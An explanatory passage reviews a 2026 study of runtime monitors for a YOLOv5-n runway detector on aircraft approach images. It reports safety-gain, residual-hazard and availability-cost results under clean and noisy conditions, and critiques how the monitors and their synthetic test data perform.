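Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined several of these measurements in one experiment. Their model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They compared three types of monitor:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the limits for a normal approach. It doesn't examine the image.
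- The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (the variety of pixel values) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor looks at values inside the detector for each runway it reports, and rejects the image if they fall outside the ranges seen with correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a box that didn't fit it closely. The evaluation used three measures, each a share of all images: errors that the monitor rejects (safety gain), errors that it accepts (residual hazard), and correctly processed images that it rejects (availability cost). The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

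| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement one another. But only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance on these images. Errors made up 20% of all images, so they would also make up about 20% of images rejected at random, and the operating-domain and input monitors did hardly better than that.

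The researchers then added Gaussian noise at three levels. The position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors.

| Noise | Images with errors | Input monitor: residual hazard | Input monitor: availability cost | Model-scope monitor: residual hazard | Model-scope monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |
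| Large | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The input monitor rejected almost every noisy image, including the 68% of images at the lowest noise level that the detector still processed correctly, probably because noise creates many small false edges. These rejections are correct as an alarm about the camera, since even small noise raised the error rate by 12 percentage points, but using them to filter single images leaves the aircraft without runway detection. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare. This argument holds for a broken sensor but not for noise that appears every evening.

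The model-scope monitor failed in the opposite direction. At medium noise, it rejected only 6% of the images with errors but more than a third of the correct ones, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. A likely reason is that noise often made the detector miss the runway altogether. When the detector outputs nothing, the monitor has no internal values to check.

The input monitor performed perfectly on noise but not on every corruption. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor accepted 85% of these errors.

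The noise results may also be too favourable to the input monitor because its reference set was unusually clean. Dario and colleagues trained the detector on images generated with Google Earth Studio and added noise to the finished images. A real camera always has some noise, so the same monitor might reject normal images from a working sensor. Their dataset also contains real landing footage, which they left out because the detector was trained only on synthetic images. Running the monitor on this footage without added noise would show how many of its alarms come from using a real camera.
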